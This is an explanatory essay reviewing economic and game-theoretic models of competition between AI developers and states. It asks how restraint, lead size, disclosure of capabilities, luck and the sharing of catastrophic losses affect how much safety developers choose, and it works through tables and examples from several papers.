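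According to UChicago Harris, if one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. One reason is that losing to a careful rival is less dangerous, which makes winning less urgent.

In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, one lab's restraint is less likely to spread when there are more labs. If labs start at equal speeds and one slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times one lab's business, where N is the number of labs. Otherwise they speed up. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. The prize must be worth more than three times the business with three labs, and more than eight times with four.

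The promise must also be hard to withdraw, because a commitment that a company can easily revise gives its rivals little reason to slow down. Qi recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if safety measures fell behind. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued.

A public developer that puts safety before speed could reduce the risk by winning in place of a less careful firm, and according to UChicago Harris it could also encourage private firms to be more careful. But its caution makes it slow. If a public developer with the same resources as each firm joins the four-firm example and spends only 10 percent of its resources on speed, it wins about 9 percent of the time, and the overall risk falls only from 26.6 to 25.2 percent. With four times the resources, it wins 27 percent of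 the time and the risk falls to 22.3 percent.

The private firms do not become more careful in either case, because they gain nothing when the public developer succeeds. If that success were worth 25 to each of them, they would cut their spending on speed from 26.8 to 25.2 percent of their resources, and the overall risk would fall to 20.9 percent. A public project that shares its benefits with private firms could therefore be safer than one that excludes them.

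### The dangers of having fewer developers

Models of speed and safety leave out who would control AGI and what they would do with it. *Should there be just one western AGI project* weighs the benefit of less racing against the risk of more concentrated power. A single project would have no other Western developer to check it, the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI, and the project would be more closely tied to the US government. The effect on racing is also uncertain, because China might speed up in response. Merging American companies would still leave foreign competitors in the race.

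In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, Cowen (2026) prefers that the market stay highly competitive, with the leading companies roughly tied. Cowen thinks the head of each company sincerely believes that the world would be best off if their own company won, and thinks the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI. If they are even partly right about one another, a policy that leaves only one company in the race carries a serious risk of leaving the wrong one.

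Policies that limit the number of competitors also benefit the companies that stay. Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, note that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Those firms might also ask for regulation because, as Bueno de Mesquita argues, a rule binding everyone reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A company with either motive would support the same rule, so its support is weak evidence of which motive it has.

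The mergers that concentrate power most also reduce risk most. In the example, merging six firms into three lowers the risk by about 3 percentage points, while merging the last two into one lowers it by about 8.

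## Is a close race more dangerous than one with a clear leader?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, makes the usual argument that a close race is more dangerous. If Chinese labs are level with American ones or just behind, companies will feel more pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments may hesitate to regulate. The 2013 model also supports this view when capabilities are public, because the leader invests more in safety the further ahead it is.

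Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, show that a close race can also be safer than one with a clear leader. They model two states competing for a decisive military or political advantage. The effect of a gap between them depends on how hostile the states are and how capable the trailing state is.

### Waiting, deploying cautiously or deploying boldly

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period both states see both levels, and each decides whether to wait or deploy the technology. If the race continues, each then has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and wins without risk, so waiting may let a state win safely.

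A state at level 2 can deploy boldly, using the most powerful version it can build, or cautiously, using a weaker version that it understands better. A state at level 1 can build only the weaker version and doesn't yet understand it well, so it can only deploy boldly. A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster or achieve nothing, in which case the race goes on.

President Eisenhower faced a similar choice over how to deploy nuclear weapons. He gave American commanders in Europe authority to use them if the Soviet Union invaded, which made a fast response more likely. He knew that it also made an accidental nuclear war more likely.

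The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both states −1. Enmity, e, means the same as in the 2013 model and lies between 0 and 1, so they would rather lose than have a disaster.

### When a laggard gambles

Suppose waiting would cost the laggard an expected loss of L, which is its enmity times the chance that the leader wins. One attempt wins with probability g, causes a disaster with probability d and otherwise leaves the laggard where it was. The expected loss from making the attempt is d + (1 − g − d)L. This is smaller than L, so that gambling is worthwhile, if

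$$(g+d)\,L > d.$$

If g were zero, the laggard would gamble only if L were above 1, which is impossible because enmity is below 1. So a laggard with no chance of winning never gambles, however hostile it is.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the leader waits until it has mastered the technology. A laggard that also waits has a 10 percent chance of mastering it first. If the laggard deploys now, it has a 30 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. A weaker laggard that deploys now runs the same risk of disaster but has only a 3 percent chance of winning.

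If the laggard catches up, its chance of winning by waiting rises to 50 percent. It can now also deploy the weaker version cautiously, which gives it a 39 percent chance of winning and carries a 1 percent chance of disaster.

| Laggard's position | Enmity | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from deploying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind, capable | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.21 | Wait |
| Behind, capable | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.42 | Gamble |
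| Behind, weak | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.57 | Wait |
| Caught up | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.07 | Deploy cautiously |
| Caught up | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.19 | Deploy cautiously |

At an enmity of 0.2, the laggard stays out of the race while it is behind, so catching up raises its risk of causing a disaster on its next move from zero to 1 percent. At 0.6, catching up lowers that risk from 10 percent to 1 percent. The capable laggard switches from waiting to gambling at an enmity of about 0.28, and the weak one at about 0.85.

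The example leaves out the leader's response. In the full model, a leader that expects the laggard to gamble may deploy sooner, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

Cabral and Anderson's *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* finds a related pattern in a general contest where players choose only how much their fortunes vary. Patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. But in Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard stops taking risks when it is very far behind, because a failed gamble can leave it worse off than losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* directly tests for the tendency to take risks when behind.

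### How much does the gap matter?

Let p be the chance that one attempt with the weaker version ends the race, by victory or disaster. When two states are level and both wait, each expects to lose e/2. By the rule above, a cautious deployment is worthwhile if p × e/2 exceeds its risk of disaster. If p × e/2 is below that risk, neither state deploys until it has mastered the technology, and there is no danger with or without a gap between them.

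Stafford and colleagues prove that ep has a second, higher threshold. Between the two thresholds, a tie is riskier than a gap, and above the second, a gap is riskier. The proof requires cautious deployment to be safe enough, bold deployment to carry an intermediate risk, and knowledge to grow either slowly enough or fast enough.

A gap between the states can raise the risk of disaster much more than it lowers it. In one of their examples, a bold deployment carries an 11 percent risk of disaster, a cautious one carries a 1 percent risk, and each state has a 1 percent chance of advancing per period. If p is 14 percent and enmity is 0.9, solving the model gives a 41 percent chance that the race ends in disaster when one state is behind, and a 7 percent chance when they are level. If enmity is 0.5, the chances are 6.7 percent with a gap and 6.8 percent without one.

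A tie can be clearly more dangerous than a gap if knowledge grows faster. With a 25 percent chance of advancing per period and all other settings as in the next example, a race at low enmity can have an 8.7 percent chance of disaster when developers are tied, compared with 3.7 percent when there is a gap.

Enmity between great powers could plausibly be very high. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. This is conjecture, but a gap is dangerous when the laggard is willing to take such risks to catch up.

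### When a safety discovery raises the risk

Risk compensation means acting more boldly because a safety improvement has made each action less dangerous. Stafford and colleagues find that this bolder behavior can more than cancel the improvement. They vary the risk of disaster from a bold deployment and hold the risk from a cautious one at 5 percent. The table gives the overall chance that a race with a leader and a laggard ends in disaster, found by solving the model with their settings.

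| Risk from one bold deployment | Overall risk, enmity 0.3 | Overall risk, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| 25% | 3.7% | 26.7% |
| 18% | 9.4% | 19.3% |
| 16% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 6% | 6.4% | 6.4% |

At an enmity of 0.3, neither state deploys boldly if doing so carries a risk above about 20 percent. Both wait while one is ahead, and deploy cautiously if the laggard catches up. If the risk is between about 17 and 20 percent, they deploy boldly when they are level. Below about 17 percent, they deploy boldly in every position. A discovery that cuts the risk of a bold deployment from 25 to 16 percent therefore raises the overall risk from 3.7 to 17.1 percent.

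Once both states are as bold as they can be, making a bold deployment less risky reduces the overall risk. They reach that point when the risk of a bold deployment falls to about 17 percent if enmity is 0.3, or about 30 percent if it is 0.6. The same discovery that raises the overall risk between mild rivals lowers it between hostile ones, from 26.7 to 17.1 percent, because the hostile rivals were already deploying boldly. More enmity still never makes the race safer. Between mild rivals, even a discovery that cuts the risk of a bold deployment from 25 to 6 percent leaves the overall risk higher than before.

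When the model has several equilibria, these figures use the least dangerous one. Real rivals might settle on a worse one.

I put more weight on the finding that risk compensation erodes the benefit of safety research than on the finding that it reverses that benefit. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a related model of competing AI companies, built by a team that includes Stafford, Trager and Dafoe. In that model too, bolder choices can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, but an increase in risk requires restrictive assumptions and is "highly unlikely to apply in practice". The sudden jumps in the table are probably partly due to the small number of versions a state can choose from. If a state could become slightly bolder, a slight improvement would not have to trigger a large change in behavior.

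A reversal might still happen with military robots, for example. Major powers have held back from fully autonomous weapons for fear of horrific mistakes, but a modest improvement in reliability could persuade them to deploy weapons that are still dangerous. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the results can reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

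### Can a leader afford to spend its lead on safety?

If the laggard is weak or only mildly hostile, the leader can delay deployment to understand its own technology better, and the main danger is that the laggard catches up. But a capable and hostile laggard may deploy during the delay. The leader therefore needs to know whether the laggard could win with the technology it already has, and the size of the lead in months doesn't show that.

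The length of the lead still matters for how long a pause can last. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's discoveries. The second source dries up as the gap closes, so a leader that stops completely stays ahead for longer than its original lead. In a simplified version with constant research speed, the ratio of the two times is

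$$\frac{\text{time to catch up}}{\text{original lead}}=\frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u},$$

where u is the follower's progress from the leader's discoveries divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. If u is 3.9, a six-month lead allows a pause of about twelve months. If u is close to zero, it allows only six.

Gan takes the twelve-month figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and works backward from it to calculate how much the follower must depend on the leader. In the fuller model, where research speeds up, the follower depends on the leader for 81 percent of its initial progress. Nobody has measured the real share, and a follower that did more of its own research would catch up sooner.

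A leader that slows down without stopping also uses up its lead. It stays ahead if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, but a smaller lead leaves less time for any later pause. The timing of the slowdown also matters. In Gan's scenario, some rules that make the leader's own development safer raise the worldwide risk because they slow the leader late in the takeoff period (the time from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses top experts in every field). The follower can then catch up when AI is already very capable.

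The follower in Gan's model always develops at full speed, so the model cannot show whether a follower would become more reckless or more careful as the gap closed. Stafford and colleagues' model lets the follower choose how careful to be, but it does not represent time. A leader planning a pause needs to account for both the follower's choice and the timing.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States could slow down without falling behind because its main advantage is computing power, of which it has about nine times as much as China. A leading American lab has perhaps 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if the two were equally capable. The American lab could then give up some of its lead and still match its rival's pace using only part of its computers. Parrack adds that theft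 could suddenly erase the lead, so labs should use some of the time they gain to improve security.

### Should governments widen or narrow the gap?

Anthropic wants the United States to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip export controls and stopping Chinese labs from training models on the outputs of American ones. The gap may already be growing. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind under export controls and a crackdown on such copying.

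In Stafford and colleagues' model, widening the gap makes the race safer if it leaves the laggard unable to win even by gambling. A smaller gap between hostile states can make it more dangerous by turning a cautious equal into a laggard willing to gamble. Export controls might also increase enmity, which would make the laggard more willing to take the risk. Anthropic also wants a large lead because it considers Chinese government control of the most advanced AI dangerous in itself. The model doesn't cover this concern because it treats the two states as interchangeable.

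Helping a laggard catch up can increase the danger at first, because a state that is too weak to gamble becomes more dangerous as it improves and becomes safer only when it is close to the leader. In this model, knowledge brings both power and an understanding of how to use it safely. A laggard that stole a powerful AI model without learning how to control it would gain only the power, so we should not expect it to become more careful.

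Stafford and colleagues warn against treating their results as general advice to shrink or enlarge the gap between competitors. They think it may work better to reduce enmity, or to use rewards and penalties to discourage both sides from deploying a dangerous technology.

Stafford and Trager (2022) examine one such reward in *The IAEA Solution*. The leader shares some discoveries, and in return the laggard stops pursuing the most dangerous technology, much as states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. Sharing can work where payments fail, because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise. When near-term advances are valuable and the stakes of coming first are high, a deal is possible only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is too far behind cannot compel the leader to make one.

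### What carries over from states to companies?

A company that can release a model now or study it for longer faces the same basic choice. Stafford and colleagues find the same patterns when a disaster harms only the state that deployed, rather than both sides equally, and when there are more than two players. With three players and intermediate enmity, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than a single leader or a three-way tie.

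Enmity probably varies more among companies. A large company with other profitable businesses can survive second place in AI. A start-up that expects to go bankrupt if it loses has much more reason to gamble, particularly if its owners can lose only what they invested.

Waiting also costs a company more than it costs a state. In the model, research advances at a fixed rate and costs nothing, so a state can wait indefinitely. Stafford and colleagues recognize that a state might deploy a risky technology just to end the race if competing became expensive enough. They expect this to be rare, since states can usually seek security in other ways. A company spending investors' money with little revenue has fewer alternatives, so the model may understate how often trailing companies take that risk.

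A company may also not know that it is trailing. In the model, each side can see the other's knowledge level, but AI companies' internal capabilities are often private, as Fudenberg and Koh point out. A company that compares its unreleased model with a competitor's public one could think it is ahead when it is behind.

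## Does knowing rivals' progress make developers more careful?

A company that wrongly believes it is behind may take risks that it would avoid if it knew the truth. But a company that learns its rival is level with it may also take more risks. In the 2013 model, where the team with the top score always wins, public knowledge of capabilities is often more dangerous than private knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck partly decide the race and conclude that public knowledge is then usually safer. Their account of how luck changes the race holds up well, but their comparison of public with private knowledge has a serious problem.

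Here, knowing a rival's progress means knowing how capable the rival is. Fudenberg and Koh study a separate matter, knowing whether a rival has slowed down.

### Adding luck to the race

The players are two states competing to build a powerful military technology, such as a new biological weapon or an advanced AI. Capability, safety (s), enmity (e) and μ mean the same as in the 2013 model, and a state's score, k, is again its capability minus its safety level. Only the rule for winning changes. State i beats state j with probability

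$$\Pr(i\text{ wins})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-m(k_i-k_j)\bigr)},$$

where m is decisiveness. If m is zero, the race is a coin toss whatever the states do. As m grows, the higher score wins more reliably, and in the limit this is the 2013 model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers must search among many possible routes to a new technology, and high when the technology is an iteration of an existing one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's summary of the work, *Information in risky technology races*, gives an example of luck from the race for the atomic bomb. Enrico Fermi was the first to use graphite to slow neutrons, but Soviet scientists had already made the same discovery, despite being behind in the race, and failed to apply it.

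### The same lead in two races

Suppose e = 0.9 and two states, which know they are equally capable, both take every precaution (s = 1). Each wins half the time and gets 0.1 if its rival succeeds, so each expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. If one lowered its safety to 0.9, its score would be 0.1 higher than its rival's.

If m is 2, a lead of 0.1 gives a 55 percent chance of winning. The state would expect 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.54, slightly less than before, so it doesn't reduce its safety. If m is about 29, the same lead gives a 95 percent chance of winning. The state would expect 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, so it reduces its safety.

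Its rival can do the same, and the equilibrium shows where this ends. When equal states both choose s, a tiny cut of ε raises a state's chance of winning by mε/4. Each unit of that chance is worth es, the difference between winning and losing. The cut also costs ε/2, because the state would have won half the time anyway and its technology is now less safe. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

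$$s=\frac{2}{em},$$

with a maximum of 1. At m = 2, both states keep every precaution. At m = 29, both choose a safety level of about 0.08, and the race ends in disaster 92 percent of the time.

When luck also affects who wins the race, developers who know they are equally capable abandon all precautions only in the limiting case. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this helps explain why leading AI labs were publishing their capability results while still investing significantly in safety, which the 2013 model would not predict.

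### What rivals learn from disclosure

Disclosure can reveal that the states are close together or far apart. At m = 10 and e = 0.9, two equal states each choose a safety level of 0.22, and the chance of disaster is 78 percent. If one state is a point ahead, the chance is 9 percent.

Nearly all of this improvement comes from the leader, which takes almost every precaution because it will win about 90 percent of the time anyway. The laggard is no more careful than before. Its safety is 0.21, about the same as that of a developer level with its rival. It rarely wins, but most of the remaining danger comes from the cases where it does so by luck.

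Closeness matters less when the race is less decisive. At m = 3, the chance of disaster is 26 percent when developers are evenly matched and 9 percent when they are one point apart. At m = 2, a gap makes disaster more likely, because evenly matched developers take every precaution, while a developer half a point behind lowers its safety to about 0.85.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare disclosure with secrecy by averaging over all the capabilities that the states might have, with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44. The table gives the chance of disaster, in percent, calculated from their published equations.

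| Decisiveness (m) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 28 | 18 |
| 6 | 5 | 43 | 44 |
| 10 | 11 | 47 | 52 |
| No luck | 20 | 49 | 49 |

Public information is safer than private information at low decisiveness and more dangerous above about m = 6. The last row shows a tie only because of the values chosen. With the same enmity and a larger μ, public information is more dangerous than private when there is no luck.

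Decisiveness itself usually raises the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this for the first two columns, except where the risk is zero. Under public information, they prove only that the risk is higher in a perfectly decisive race than in one whose winner is almost random. In their simulations, the risk rises steeply and then falls slightly once m passes about 20.

They explain the crossover by two opposing effects of a race becoming less decisive. Laggards win more often, which is dangerous because they take fewer precautions. But each state also gains less by cutting safety, so it takes more precautions. Under public information, the second effect is strong because the most dangerous races are between near-equals, whose chances of winning depend heavily on small differences in score. Under private information, a weak state doesn't know whether its rival is also weak, and keeps taking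 risks.

### A problem with the private-information figures

The formula behind the private-information column solves the game only when there is no luck. In the 2013 model, scores crowd together under private information, which makes every cut in safety more effective. Luck should weaken this effect, because a developer that passes a rival's score is no longer guaranteed to beat that rival, but the published formula still applies the effect at full strength.

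For example, the result is impossible at m = 3. The formula gives a state of average capability a safety level of 0.63. That level would be the state's best choice only if a small cut in safety raised its chance of winning by about 0.88 per unit of safety, but the win function never rises faster than m/4, which is 0.75. The state would therefore do better by taking more precautions.

Solving the game numerically with the stated win function gives a risk under private information of about 13 percent when decisiveness is m = 3 and 34 percent when m = 6. The corresponding risks under public information are higher, at 18 and 44 percent. Disclosure therefore increases risk at the values Emery-Xu and colleagues chose to illustrate their result.

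Public information could still be safer at other values, as it is in the 2013 model when enmity and μ are both low. The corrected figures don't affect the finding that luck makes developers more careful when they know they are equally capable, because that finding depends only on the public-information case. But they leave little support for the general rule that capabilities should be public until a race becomes highly decisive. The difference between the two models' conclusions about information seems to come mostly from the formula and less from luck.

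### When the loser's safety also counts

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the outcome, as they would if both states ran risky tests during the race. They weight the winner's safety by γ, which is between 0.5 and 1, and the loser's by 1 − γ.

This makes the race more dangerous. When no state knows any capability, the equilibrium safety level is multiplied by 1 − e(1 − γ), up to the usual maximum of 1. With e = 0.9, μ = 1.44 and no luck, safety falls from 0.8 to 0.44 if the two states' precautions count equally, and the risk rises from 20 to 56 percent. A state's own precautions now protect it less when it wins. Some of their effect comes instead when its rival wins, an outcome the state values at only 0.1.

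However, weak states may become more careful. A state that expects to lose can still prevent a disaster, and it has reason to do so unless its rival's success would be just as bad for it. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that if losers can cause disasters, policymakers should shift their attention from the least capable developers to more capable ones. But they find that the overall incentive to leave safety to others is the stronger effect.

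### How well do historical races fit?

Emery-Xu and colleagues offer one historical case for each combination of what rivals know about each other's progress and how far apart they are. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed that the two countries were close in space technology, and the United States sped up a delayed satellite program. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to race. Most countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have not tried to catch up.

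These cases show that beliefs about a rival can change the pace of a race, but they are weak evidence about safety. The modellers picked the four cases themselves, so the cases cannot test the model. The missile case also differs from the model, because the United States was misinformed, while states in the model know the range of capabilities a rival might have. Accurate disclosure might have slowed the American buildup by correcting a false belief, but this doesn't show that two states should learn they are close when they really are.

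The atomic bomb is their example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, American and British officials had a much clearer idea of what building a bomb would require. Spending rose sharply, and the United States later went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Fear of Germany and the war also encouraged haste, so we cannot attribute the change to decisiveness alone.

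### Benchmarks, leaks and unreleased models

Published benchmarks make the capabilities of released AI models fairly public, but a company's best internal model may be well ahead of anything it has released. Two companies whose public models get the same scores could therefore think they are level when one has a large lead. In a decisive race, that mistake would lead both to invest less in safety. Publishing internal results would correct the mistake, but would do harm if the companies were in fact level.

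Whether knowing rivals' progress makes developers more careful also depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how strongly a lead determines who wins. Benchmarks don't measure this. A small lead may reliably predict the winner if progress comes mainly from adding computing power to known methods, but a company that is behind could still win if progress depends on finding a new method. Decisiveness could also change quickly, so a disclosure policy that is safe this year may not be safe next year.

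A rival can learn from a leak that a result is achievable, as well as where it stands in the race. Bostrom's *Information hazards* points out that merely demonstrating that something is possible can help others replicate it. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model leaves out this effect because each state's capability is fixed before the race. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) says that OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. OpenAI may have inferred from the rumors that it was behind, that the problem was solvable, or both.

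Safety warnings can also reveal capabilities. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped defenders fix the flaws, but competitors also learned from it that Anthropic had a model capable of finding them. Anthropic published some benchmark results at the same time. Ding notes that the public record doesn't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

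In Ding's model, a lab that finds evidence of a dangerous capability can warn the public or stay silent. A warning makes a rival more worried about the danger, which gives it a reason not to rush. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the rival also infers that the lab has probably made progress, which is a reason to speed up if the rival can still catch up. A lab with a valuable lead loses most when its rival speeds up, so it has the strongest reason to stay silent. In Ding's numerical example, 18 percent of advanced labs with such evidence warn the public, compared with 28 percent of less advanced ones, and the rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings.

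If the lead were too large to close, the same news would discourage the rival. Older economic work on patent races suggests the same. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) cites studies in which firms compete hardest when they are close together, and others in which a firm discloses its progress to persuade competitors to give up. A developer that expects disclosure to scare off its rivals will want to publish, even if it misjudges its lead.

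Ding also considers a confidential channel through which labs can warn some defenders without telling rivals. With this channel added to the example, the rival accelerates after only 8 percent of public warnings, and about 31 percent of advanced labs and 33 percent of the others now report what they find. A public warning still implies a 60 percent chance that the lab is advanced. But if the rival accelerated any more often, every advanced lab would report confidentially instead, and only labs not worth chasing would warn publicly. So for safety findings at least, defenders can learn about a danger without every competitor learning who is ahead.

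## Who bears the cost of a catastrophe, and does a larger one deter racing?

In most of the models so far, a catastrophe hurts every developer, whoever causes it. In one prominent model, the size of the catastrophe does not affect how careful developers are. Whether a larger catastrophe deters racing depends on who bears the loss and on whether a developer that holds back makes the catastrophe less likely.

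### When only the careless developer suffers

A company that releases a dangerous product may ruin itself while its competitors are unharmed. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with this kind of personal risk. Two developers work through a series of rounds toward a large prize. A developer that skips safety precautions moves s times as fast as a careful one, so it always finishes before a careful rival. But with probability p it has a disaster and loses everything it has gained. Two developers that make the same choice finish together and split the prize.

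In this evolutionary model, developers copy others who are doing better instead of calculating their best responses. They occasionally make mistakes or experiment, and the modellers work out which behavior spreads.

Suppose the race is short, so that the prize matters far more than any income along the way. We measure each developer's average gain per round in units where the whole prize, won at a careful developer's pace, is worth 1. Two careful developers get 1/2 each. If only one is careful, it gets nothing and its careless rival gets (1 − p)s, because the rival wins the whole prize, and sooner. Two careless developers get (1 − p)s/2 each.

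Developers are better off all being careful than all being careless if 1/2 is more than (1 − p)s/2, which means

$$p > 1-\frac{1}{s}.$$

Careful behavior spreads only under a stricter condition. It has to earn more than careless behavior when half of a developer's rivals are careful and half are careless. This requires 1/2 + 0 to be more than (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2, or

$$p > 1-\frac{1}{3s}.$$

If careless development is 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are a 33 percent and a 78 percent chance of disaster. Below 33 percent, developers take risks and are better off for it. Above 78 percent, the danger to themselves is enough to make them careful. Between the two, they would all be better off being careful, but careless behavior spreads anyway. Han and colleagues argue that this middle region is the only one where a short race needs safety regulation. But they count only the developers'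 own payoffs, so their result doesn't mean the public should accept a 30 percent chance of disaster.

Within the middle region, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 67 percent and in a coordination game above that. Carelessness still spreads until the risk reaches 78 percent, because the only careful developer in a group has such a low payoff. With five developers, the upper threshold rises to 94 percent because a larger group is more likely to include a careless developer that takes the prize.

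These thresholds depend on the assumption that the prize disappears when a careless winner has a disaster. If the surviving rival collected it instead, and two careless developers had disasters independently, the middle region would shrink to between about 58 and 59 percent. A company often gains customers when a competitor's product fails, so the model probably exaggerates the dilemma for ordinary product failures.

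In a long race, where income along the way matters more than the prize, developers can take more precautions than is best for them. Suppose they share a market worth 4 a round, precautions cost each careful developer 1, and nobody detects carelessness. They are then better off if all are careless, as long as the risk is below 50 percent. But a strategy of starting careful and then copying the rival's last move can displace carelessness at risks as low as 25 percent. Han and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging risk-taking in some long races.

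They also let a disaster wipe out the careful rival's gains. In a short race this leaves both thresholds unchanged, because a careful developer that loses the race has almost no gains to wipe out. In the long race above, it raises the 25 percent threshold to 50 percent, so developers are no longer too careful.

Developers might also restrain each other. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) add careful developers that sacrifice some speed to slow down a careless rival, for example by refusing to collaborate with it. If the sanction stops both developers, careful behavior spreads throughout the middle region. But sanctions can also suppress risk-taking that would have benefited the developers. Rewarding careful rivals avoids this problem. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous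 Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) find that carelessness spreads less when a few developers have many competitors and most have only a few. Regulators might then influence the whole industry through a few well-connected companies.

### When everyone suffers

In these models, a disaster can at most take away what a developer has gained. But an AI that escapes human control could leave every developer far worse off than if nobody had built it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, concludes that the size of such a loss has no effect on when rivals deploy.

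Two players can each deploy AGI at any time, and the first to do so ends the race. Deploying costs I. With probability π the AGI works and produces a prize V, of which the other player gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D. The expected payoffs to the leader, which deploys, and the follower, which doesn't, are

$$L=(1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I,\qquad F=S\pi V-(1-\pi)D.$$

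The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both. It therefore cancels when a player works out how much better it is to lead than to follow:

$$L-F=(1-2S)\pi V-I.$$

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent, the prize is 10 and goes entirely to the leader, deploying costs 1, and a catastrophe costs each player 100. Deploying yields 5 − 50 − 1 = −46, while letting the rival deploy yields −50. Each player therefore tries to deploy first, although both would get 0 if neither deployed. If a catastrophe cost 1,000, the payoffs would be −496 and −500, and deploying first would still be better by 4.

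With the original loss of 100, a player prefers leading to following once the prize exceeds 2, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only if the prize exceeds 102. The range between these two thresholds is the model's "suicide region". At a loss of 1,000, the region extends from 2 to 1,002.

The probability of catastrophe doesn't cancel in the same way, because an AGI that is likely to fail is also unlikely to win the prize. With a prize of 10, neither player wants to lead once the chance of catastrophe passes 90 percent. Tan expects "warning shots", limited disasters that alert people to the danger, to do little unless they lead governments to change the payoffs. That follows if developers learn only how bad a catastrophe would be. But a warning shot could slow them down if it convinced them that their own systems would almost certainly fail.

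The loss also stops cancelling out if a player thinks itself safer than its rival. If the player gives its own AGI a 60 percent chance of working and its rival's only 50 percent, the advantage of leading rises from 4 to 15. With a loss of 1,000, it rises to 105, so a larger catastrophe makes the player hurry more. A player that trusted its rival more than itself would have reason to wait, but Cowen describes AI executives as distrusting one another, which suggests that such players are rare.

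### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In this comparison, Tan assumes that if one player doesn't deploy, the other will. Suppose instead that each can choose never to deploy, and that if both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first. The same numbers then give this table, with A's payoff listed first.

| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −50, −46 |
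| **A deploys** | −46, −50 | −48, −48 |

If B deploys, A still does slightly better by deploying. But if B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back too, and −46 by deploying. This is a coordination game, and A does better on average by holding back if B is more than about 4 percent likely, in A's view, to hold back. At a loss of 1,000, a 0.4 percent chance is enough to make holding back the better choice. So a larger catastrophe deters a player that sees any real chance that its rival will hold back.

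In the RAND Corporation report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that which game two countries are playing depends on the loss they share. Each country either develops AGI at a normal pace or accelerates. The first to reach it receives a payoff of A and the second receives B. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss c from the added danger.

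A country that accelerates while its rival doesn't gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of being first, and loses c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds c, and in a coordination game if it is less than c. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.1, for example, the gain is 32, so a country would accelerate alone if c were 20 but not if c were 40.

If its rival is already accelerating, though, a country gains 32 by accelerating too, no matter how large c is. It bears c either way, so c again cancels out. In both models, racing is the better response to a rival that is certain to race, but only one of them assumes that the rival is certain to race.

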